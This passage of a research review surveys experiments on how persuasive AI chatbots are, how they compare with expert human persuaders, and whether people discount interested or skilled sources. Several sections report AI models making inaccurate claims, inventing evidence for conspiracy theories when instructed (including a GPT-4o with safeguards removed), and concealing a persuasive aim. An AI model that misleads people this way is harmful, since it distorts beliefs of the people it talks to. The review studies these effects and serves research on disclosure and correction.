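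Laboratory results may not carry over to the rest of life. Benjamin notes that paying people for accuracy does not eliminate their errors, and that experience tends to reduce but not eliminate them. Students, who make up most of the samples, are often less biased than other groups. A realistic setting can reduce or increase errors. Accounting students underinferred less when the experimenter presented the task as an accounting problem, but participants in an experimental market neglected base rates more when trading shares than when the same problem involved balls and urns.

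A more basic problem with arguments is that nobody can look up how often an equally convincing essay would exist if its conclusion were false. In the task with chips, the experimenter states how often each bag would produce a red chip. Basketball fans do not have such figures, but they have watched many games, and a researcher can check their estimates against thousands of other games. A reader has to estimate the figure for an essay from what she knows about its author, which may be little if the author is an AI system released last month.

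A participant in the card task would also know that the card was drawn at random, whereas someone arguing with her has looked through the evidence first and chosen what to present.

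## Experiments in which AI systems try to change people's minds

In a typical persuasion experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, talk to a persuader who argues for one side, and then rate their agreement again. Researchers compare the change with that of a control group. These experiments are more realistic than the card tasks, but the persuader's arguments have no known likelihood ratio.

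### What makes an AI system more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. The three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025, and their samples of British adults total 76,977. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for a stance the researchers had assigned. The 707 issues were balanced between left and right, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

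The conditions moved opinion an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in two smaller American studies, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how it is conducted.

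The main purpose of the British experiments was to find out what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in its initial training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same for commercial models | 0.6 |
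| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues used a form of post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds once it has learned from a large body of text. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

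Personalisation did little to make the AI more persuasive, although public worry about AI persuasion has often centred on it. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight instructions, including one that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two well-known psychological techniques did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

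They then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also changed more minds, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but most changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time under other instructions. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.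 In such conversations, the AI made 22 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

The most persuasive AI was also among the least accurate, but falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product, perhaps because a model pushed for more facts runs short of true ones.

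### Against expert humans

People cannot produce facts this quickly, so even very good human persuaders might be at a disadvantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

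In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals, usually for about 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a control group, and how much further the AI moved it. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
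| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. For each conversation, they earned a bonus based on how they compared with the AI, and the best of them could win £1,000. Even so, the AI led them by 4.6 points on average, and none of the individual estimates for the laypeople and debaters was higher than the AI's.

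Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they were 6.0 points less persuasive before coaching and 4.1 points less persuasive after it.

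Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages made much more difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

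The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell nearly twice as far as ratings of how well the AI had understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups.

The number of claims is unlikely to explain everything, though. Judging by the size of their improvement, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they matched a restricted AI that made twelve, so each of their claims seems to have had more effect. The restriction also changed the length and pace of the AI's messages, not just their content, so listeners may have had more time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may leave less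 opportunity for counterargument.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Giving away part of an unexpected bonus is a small decision, but the result shows that the effect extended beyond survey answers.

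Most of the change in opinion had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed listeners from the first three experiments again, in most cases about ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

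### Voters who knew what the AI was for

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied candidate preferences, which people might be expected to hold more firmly. They ran experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Each participant talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates, picked at random. In all three countries, these conversations shifted candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts usually do.

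As in the British experiments, facts mattered. Arguments about policy were more persuasive than arguments about a candidate's personality, according to Nature Asia (2025), a news service from the journal's publisher. It also reports that in all three countries the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported the candidate on the political right, even though the researchers had told it to be truthful.

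The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. Simply knowing about a persuader's aim therefore did not stop people from moving towards its conclusion, though they might have moved further without that knowledge. (Experiments that vary labels and warnings can measure the difference.)

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Political opinions are rarely true or false, so these results give little evidence about whether people resist bad arguments better than good ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false and 2% as true.

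Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75 took part. The table shows the average change. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence, except in the third row.

| AI persuader | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
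| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage in these averages. GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference, because the model agreed to argue for the theory 97% of the time. Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

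In the first study, large shifts in belief were more often towards the truth, a difference the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory tended to persuade many people that it might have some merit, while arguments against it led a smaller number to give it up.

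In the first study, people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after talking to it, and by 0.37 points after talking to the AI that argued against the theory. The second study found a similar difference in trust, but it could have been due to chance. However, in a combined analysis of all four studies, limited to conversations where the AI followed its instructions, trust and ratings were higher for the AI that argued against the theory. The paper does not reconcile these results, so the finding on trust is less certain than the finding on belief.

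Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting theories by about two-thirds but barely affected its success in arguing against them. Part of the reduction came from conversations where the AI started presenting the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the remaining conversations, it presented facts selectively and still had 64% of its usual effect. Even in the first two studies, where the AI could invent evidence, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by about 11 points. A sentence-by-sentence fact-check would have found little wrong with many of these conversations.

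Corrections worked well. After the AI had promoted a theory, participants were told that it might have lied to them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. However, the correction came immediately and used the same method as the original persuasion, a conversation with an AI that supplied facts for one side. People may have weighed the new evidence carefully or just followed whichever AI spoke last.

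In the fourth study, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that proportion by only 4 to 9 points with the three models that usually complied. People may apply a stricter standard to what they say in public than to what they believe.

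### How belief moves during a conversation

Before-and-after ratings cannot show when people changed their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement after every message from GPT-5, which sent four messages in the standard version of the experiment. Their detailed analysis covers 84 people who discussed whether social media are making people stupid. About half hardly moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to the AI's side. The others moved a long way at the start, then drifted part of the way back, ending an average of 44 points closer.

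The division into two groups calls for some caution because the statistical method was set to find two, and would have done so even if people varied smoothly. Moore and colleagues say the groups mainly reflect how far people moved overall. Repeated questions may also change how people answer.

If the drift back is real, a regular pattern of jumping and retreating would suggest that the first message had too much influence, because a correct reasoner's belief has no predictable drift. But a listener who is learning how skilled the persuader is can produce the same curve without making a mistake, as the listener who gave high skill a 10% chance did. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to ask about the persuader as well as the proposition.

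Moore and colleagues also ran the same conversations with language models in place of the human listeners. In one version, the persuader only repeated that the proposition was true or false. On average, this moved an ordinary language model more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, GPT-5's arguments left the simulated listener at 3% agreement, while repetition alone raised it to 92%. This is a reason to be wary of tests such as Cheng and You's, which measure persuasion only on language models.

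### Do people respond to reasons or to quantity?

The main finding of these experiments is that facts persuade, but there is disagreement about what this shows about people. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, calls the results of the 2025 studies in Britain and in the three elections "a good thing". On this favourable reading, people change their minds when they receive relevant new information, as a reasonable person should. The unfavourable reading is that people respond to the number of claims they hear, without allowing for how the persuader chose them or whether they are true.

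Several findings support the favourable reading, because they would be unlikely if people ignored content altogether. Facts persuaded people more than stories, flattery of their values or personal targeting did. Arguments against conspiracy theories produced more very large changes of mind than arguments for them. When the AI had to be accurate, it lost most of its ability to promote the theories but almost none of its ability to refute them. People also quickly abandoned a false belief once someone corrected it.

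The best evidence for the unfavourable reading comes from the 2026 experiments with human experts. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. Whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (correlation 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues also found that false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

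This shows that people could not detect false claims, but not necessarily that they were irrational. A listener who cannot check a statistic during a conversation has to rely on her estimate of how often such a source is right. If 80% of an AI's claims are accurate, it is reasonable for her to believe a typical claim, and she will believe the false ones too. If she makes a mistake, it is in misjudging the source or in assuming that true claims must add up to a fair account.

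The number of claims can also be good evidence, since true conclusions usually have more facts in their favour. Judging by the number of claims works fairly well with people, who run out of material, but listeners may be applying the same rule to a machine that could produce twenty claims for either side.

### Why the size of the shift cannot settle it

Suppose a listener moves from 50% to 63% after a conversation with an AI, roughly the shift the AI produced in the 2026 experiments. If these numbers are probabilities, she has treated the conversation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.7. The 13-point shift alone does not show whether she updated too much or too little. She updated too much if the AI could have argued equally well for the other side, and too little if it told her something decisive that she had not known.

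On most political questions, a rating such as 63% agreement with a proposal to raise a tax expresses a mixture of predictions and values, so it is not a probability. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their propositions have no correct answer because they are largely subjective.

Averages over many people can show whether listeners correct for an advocate, because listeners with accurate expectations should not move towards the advocate on average. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but they still moved on average towards whichever candidate it had been randomly assigned to support. Each participant heard one side's best facts and apparently made too little allowance for the equally persuasive case that another participant was hearing for the opponent. The AI's skill may have surprised all of them, but that would also mean they had misjudged the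 persuader.

The conspiracy experiments are a stricter test, because arguments for a false claim should lower belief in it on average if listeners' estimates about the persuader are accurate. Nearly all the theories were false, yet belief in them rose by at least 12 points whenever the AI was free to invent evidence and willing to argue for them, so participants as a group had misjudged something.

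Conspiracy theories are an unusual sample of false claims, though. The ones people have heard of tend to have some suggestive evidence behind them, so even a listener with accurate figures for claims in general could misjudge them. The result also doesn't show whether the participants' mistake was to think that an AI would not invent evidence, or to give its evidence too much weight despite realising that it might. They rated the AI near the middle of a scale from unbiased to biased whichever side it took, which suggests that many of them did not see it as an advocate.

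### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would combine the controlled evidence of the card tasks with an AI persuader that selects what to present. Participants would consider factual questions with two possible answers, equally likely to be right. Each question would have a file of 20 independent facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. A coin toss would decide which answer the AI argues for, and participants would know all this.

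The AI then presents five facts, all supporting its answer. The experimenters truthfully tell some participants that a computer drew those facts at random and they all happened to favour the AI's answer. They tell others, also truthfully, that the AI searched the whole file for facts that helped its case. The table gives the correct probability that the AI's answer is right in each situation, with five facts and with ten.

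| Facts presented, all on the AI's side | Drawn at random | Chosen by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 51% |
| 10 | 98% | 78% |

With a random draw, each fact multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, so five facts give a likelihood ratio of 7.6. If the AI chooses the facts, it can almost always find five for the right answer, but it can also find five for the wrong answer 95% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.05. It can find ten for the right answer 87% of the time and ten for the wrong answer 24% of the time, a ratio of 3.6. If it can also invent facts that participants cannot check, the number of facts is not evidence for either answer, and the correct probability is 50% in both rows.

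If people respond to reasons and allow for how the persuader selected them, their answers should be close to those in the table, and five chosen facts should move them much less than the same five drawn at random. If they respond only to the number of claims, their answers should be similar in both columns, and they should be just as persuaded when the AI is free to invent facts. Testing whether more claims persuade more isn't enough to separate the two readings, because ten chosen facts deserve more weight than five, as the table shows, so both readings predict that result.

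Asking participants how often the AI could have found this many facts for the wrong answer would help identify the error. If the true figure is 95%, a participant who says 10% has misjudged the persuader, while one who says 95% but whose belief still moves to 88% understands the persuader but has failed to use that knowledge.

A file of 20 facts is tidier than a real argument, so a second stage should use ordinary conversation. Researchers could have an AI argue both sides of several thousand questions that have settled answers participants are unlikely to know. Judges who also don't know the answers would sort the arguments by how strong they seem. Comparing how often true and false answers produce arguments of each strength would give a likelihood ratio, which would serve as a benchmark for how much each participant should update. Jones and colleagues' experiments came close to this, but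 they did not vary how the AI selected its evidence or what participants knew about that selection.

Such a benchmark would need updating with each new model, but it would cover the natural, fact-filled arguments that were so persuasive in the experiments above. If participants also rated the claim and the persuader after each message, researchers could tell whether people whose beliefs jump early and then drift back have become suspicious of the AI or have just stopped thinking about its first point.

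## Experiments on whether people discount an interested or skilled source

To correct for an advocate, a listener has to think about evidence she hasn't seen, such as the facts the advocate left out or the better argument the advocate failed to find. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly in simple games where the experimenter controls what stays hidden. More recent experiments test whether people discount what AI systems tell them.

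### Numbers missing from the screen

Selection neglect means treating the evidence one sees as if nobody had selected it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied it in a setting where participants knew exactly how the selection worked. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each task had three steps:

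1. The participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
2. A computerised source showed her every remaining number on the same side of 100 as her guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others to make three.
3. She estimated the average.

Everyone had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

Suppose the participant first sees 130 and guesses high, and the source then shows her 110, 130 and 150. The two missing numbers must be below 100, so her best guess for each is 70. The correct estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110, but the four numbers on her screen average 130.

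A comparison group saw the same numbers, with a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one. On average, the participants who had to infer the missing numbers gave estimates that leaned towards their first guess, as they would if they ignored what was missing. But among participants who followed a consistent rule, 87% either corrected fully or not at all.

Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that the others mostly didn't think to make the correction, rather than being unable to. A simple on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut neglect by about half. Neglect rose when the visible numbers were awkward to average, such as 104, 128 and 136, even though every missing number was a 70 and no harder to work out than before. If arguments work the same way, a long message full of statistics may leave a listener with less attention for what it omits.

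Silence from an interested party should be especially revealing. Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and sellers can either prove their product's quality or say nothing. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, sellers of 4s and 5s will prove their quality. The remaining products then average 2, so sellers of 3s will prove theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only sellers of 1s are silent.

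In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game of this kind, and unravelling was incomplete. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average.

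### When a weak argument backfires

People do better when they can see that someone with a stake in the answer is choosing the evidence. A weak argument for a claim can even make them believe it less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022, *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*) proposed that this happens when listeners expect a speaker to offer the best evidence available, and tested the idea with a game called the Stick Contest.

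The participant acts as a judge and decides whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one. The judge knows that one contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other wins if the judge says "shorter". If the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick, that stick is above the midpoint, but the choice suggests that none of the others is longer.

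Before judging, each of the 723 participants looked at an example set and said which stick each contestant would show. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw a weak stick, their belief in the contestant's side fell to 35 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Among the other third, belief stayed at 50. Some of them may have thought that a clever contestant would hold back the best stick to look impartial, much as the expert in Dziuda's model does.

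The fall to 35 is in the right direction, but we cannot tell whether participants corrected too little, because Barnett and colleagues did not ask them how sure they were about the contestants' behaviour. If every length from 1 to 9 inches is equally likely, a 6-inch stick picked at random should leave the judge about 58% sure of "longer". If the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four are all shorter than 6 inches and would have to average more than 4.75 for "longer" to be correct, so the right answer is only about 4%. An answer of 35% would be right for a judge who thought that half of contestants show the longest stick and half pick at random.

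The experiment also measured participants' expectations instead of changing them. People who pay closer attention might be more likely both to predict the contestants' strategy and to respond sensibly to a stick that provides weak evidence. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training participants on speakers who tend to start with weaker or stronger evidence.

### Too good to be true

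People can also discount evidence for being suspiciously good. In an experiment in Bhui and Gershman's *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, 852 Americans imagined shopping for earbuds online. They said, on a scale from −100 to +100, how much less or more likely they would be to buy a pair if most of its reviews gave three, four or five stars. Each extra star raised their answer by 29 points.

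Participants then learned that the retailer running the website also made the earbuds, which gave it a reason to tolerate fake reviews. Each extra star now added only 20 points to a product's appeal. Learning about the retailer's interest lowered the appeal of a three-star product by about 6 points and of a five-star product by about 23. For 17% of participants, a higher rating sometimes made the product less appealing.

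Bhui and Gershman explain this by "explaining away", in which an observation is weaker evidence for one cause when there is a second possible cause. In their model, a product's true quality is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5. Genuine reviews match the quality, while fake ones give five stars 80% of the time and four stars 20% of the time. If 10% of products have fake reviews, a product rated five stars has an expected quality of 4.4 and one rated four stars has 3.9. If half have fake reviews, the expected quality is 3.4 for five stars and slightly higher, 3.5, for four.

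This is closer to the theoretically correct adjustment than general distrust is, because most of the discount falls on the ratings that a cheat would produce. But the purchase was hypothetical, and nobody knows how common fake reviews are on such a site, so the experiment shows which ratings people discount more, but not whether they discount them by the right amount.

A persuader can use the same kind of reasoning to make bad news look good. Bhui and Gershman's other experiment adapted a slogan from the car rental company Avis, "We're No. 2—that means we try harder". When participants had read that richer companies could advertise more, 65% said the message made them more likely to choose the second-placed company. This dropped to 55% when they had read that both companies advertised about equally, since advertising could no longer explain the leader's popularity.

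These experiments suggest that people allow for a source's motive when it is obvious and there is a single message to judge. The contestants' aims were part of the rules of the Stick Contest, and participants learned about the retailer's interest just before they answered. People often fail to allow for selection when nothing draws their attention to what is missing, especially if the evidence they do see takes effort to process. A conversation with an AI system that supplies one fact after another seems closer to the second situation.

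### Knowing that the author is an AI

Many proposals for regulating AI persuasion call for telling people when an AI system wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

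The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. It rose by about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could also be due to chance. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 95% believed it, so they had not simply ignored it. The one exception was older people, who responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

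This does not show that people failed to correct when they should have. Knowing that a machine wrote a message is a reason to discount it only if machines are less reliable than the alternative, or better at making false claims look true. A reader who trusts an expert AI model and a policy expert equally should respond to both labels the same way. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected any factual errors in the messages.

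An "Edited by ChatGPT" label did make workplace emails less persuasive in Karabelnicoff and Madsen's *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*. The 232 participants read exchanges in which one employee advised another, and judged how likely the second was to take the advice. The emails varied in how reliable the sender was and whether the argument rested on data or personal opinion. People had written all the emails, but half the participants saw the label at the end of them.

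The label reduced belief change by about 7 points. Strong arguments changed beliefs by about 19 points more than weak ones, and reliable senders by about 21 points more than unreliable ones. The label did not detectably change either gap. Karabelnicoff and Madsen find this reassuring because people still paid attention to who was writing and how good the argument was.

But theory doesn't recommend a flat discount for a skilled persuader. The table uses the two advocates from earlier in this report. The ordinary advocate finds a strong argument with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. For the highly skilled advocate, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9. The listener starts out 50% confident that the claim is true.

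| What she hears | Correct belief, ordinary advocate | Correct belief, highly skilled advocate | Correct change | Flat discount of 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 75% | 51% | −24 | −7 |
| Weak argument | 33% | 33% | 0 | −7 |

A weak argument has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 whichever advocate makes it, so the listener should treat it the same way from both. The listener should adjust only for strong arguments, which would shrink the gap between strong and weak from 42 points to 18. Karabelnicoff and Madsen found no sign that the gap shrank. Their participants may have had good reason not to adjust, because ChatGPT can improve an email's wording without inventing the data in it. The participants were also predicting how someone else would react, which may differ from how they would react themselves.

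### Arguing back

People may also behave differently in a conversation when they believe the other party is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

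In pilot studies, people said that an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it could not really hold an opinion. So they saw little point in trying to change its mind. But a listener who doesn't argue back never finds out whether the persuader has a good answer to her objection, which could help her judge the argument.

PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a study that did not find the same difference in persuasion. Talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI. The results may differ because of the topics, since people who believe a conspiracy theory often have specific evidence in mind and may want to defend it to anyone. Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how large the difference in persuasion was.

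### Knowing that the AI wants to persuade

In August 2026, the European Union's AI Act began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. The week before, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label of that kind against a fuller disclosure. Each of the 1,500 British participants discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6, which argued for an assigned position using the instructions that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone and had no information about what each participant had been told.

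| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A card and a banner saying that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Participants who received the fuller disclosure read that the chatbot's goal was to make them support a particular, named policy. They also read that it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions, and that it had been instructed not to admit that it was trying to persuade anyone. The card also quoted the start of the chatbot's actual instructions. A banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation as a reminder.

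The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, correctly said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. Disclosing the chatbot's aim did give people new information, and those who saw this disclosure reported looking harder for flaws and thinking of more counter-arguments than people who saw only the AI label, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also saw the chatbot as more manipulative and felt colder towards it. They did not leave the conversation sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

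Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. This is good evidence that people can react to a persuader's intent, even when the persuader is a strong AI system. But it is unclear what they reacted to, because the disclosure revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal the aim all at once. Some participants may have worked out that the evidence would be one-sided, while others may have resented the secrecy. People who saw the full disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported tougher penalties for it, which fits either explanation.

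The remaining 6.3 points are also difficult to interpret. A listener with accurate expectations about an advocate does not move towards the advocate on average, so the shift suggests that participants still corrected too little. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which the earlier experiments had found large effects, and these may have better arguments in their favour than most people expect. The point about average movement also applies to probabilities, and support for a policy is not a probability. An ideal listener might have moved by more than 6.3 points on some of the 60 policies and away from the advocate on others.

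The average could also combine listeners who responded differently, as it did in Enke's experiment. If half the participants had ignored the disclosure and the other half had not changed their beliefs at all, the average persuasive effect would have fallen by half without anyone making a partial correction.

Participants knew the chatbot's goal and how it would argue, but the card didn't include any information about how good it was at persuading people, such as how often it could convince them of a wrong position. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, the informed user knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chose what to report.

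### Knowing that the AI is adapting

A persuader can be more skilled than a listener expects because it has information about her that she doesn't know it has. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case with 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset. Each had four conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, which argued against opinions they held. In two of these, the chatbot secretly or openly received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size, and was told to guess her state of mind and adjust its tone.

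Participants had the first two conversations before they knew about this, and the chatbot used the data in one of them. They rated the chatbot 3.8 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.3 when it did not. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position 53% of the time when it had the data and 26% when it did not.

Halfway through the experiment, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. Their ratings of its persuasiveness dropped by about 1.6 points, but there was no corresponding change in how far their opinions moved. One participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." This plausibly explains why the warning might not help. A listener can know that a persuader has an advantage without knowing which of its arguments the advantage has improved, or by how much.

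With 24 people, the result is suggestive at best. The disclosure always came in the middle of the session, so tiredness or familiarity could have lowered the later ratings. The chatbot with access to the data also had extra instructions about tone, which alone might have made it more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments, personalisation added very little, though it used ordinary personal information rather than live body readings. The study is most useful as a warning about measurement, because people may call a persuader less convincing and still move just as far towards its position.

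### Learning from experience

Repeated experience with a persuader could in principle teach a listener things that a label cannot, because she sees how it argues on one question after another. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave Americans a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. The questions covered general knowledge, made-up names that sounded real, and events in the following two weeks. A chat partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, tried to steer them towards an answer. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

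Quiz takers could win a £10 bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders could win the same amount for persuading them. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", but they did not know that its side was assigned at random.

| Who the quiz taker talked to | Accuracy when steered towards the right answer | Accuracy when steered towards the wrong answer |
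|---|---|---|
| AI | 82% | 55% |
| Human persuader | 78% | 62% |
| Nobody | 70% | 70% |

The AI raised people's accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15 when it argued for a falsehood. Since it did each about half the time, the effects roughly cancelled out. People who talked to it averaged about 69% accuracy, compared with 70% for those who answered alone, but their average confidence was 79%, compared with 67%. The conversations made people more confident without making them more accurate, which is a sign of too little correction if their confidence ratings are probabilities.

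Participants did not follow the AI blindly. On questions with known answers, their final answers agreed with it 94% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 40% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, though some of that difference reflects what they already knew. At those rates, answers that went against the AI were right about 91% of the time, and answers that agreed with it were right about 70% of the time. This is probably because people mostly disagreed with the AI when they were sure of the answer.

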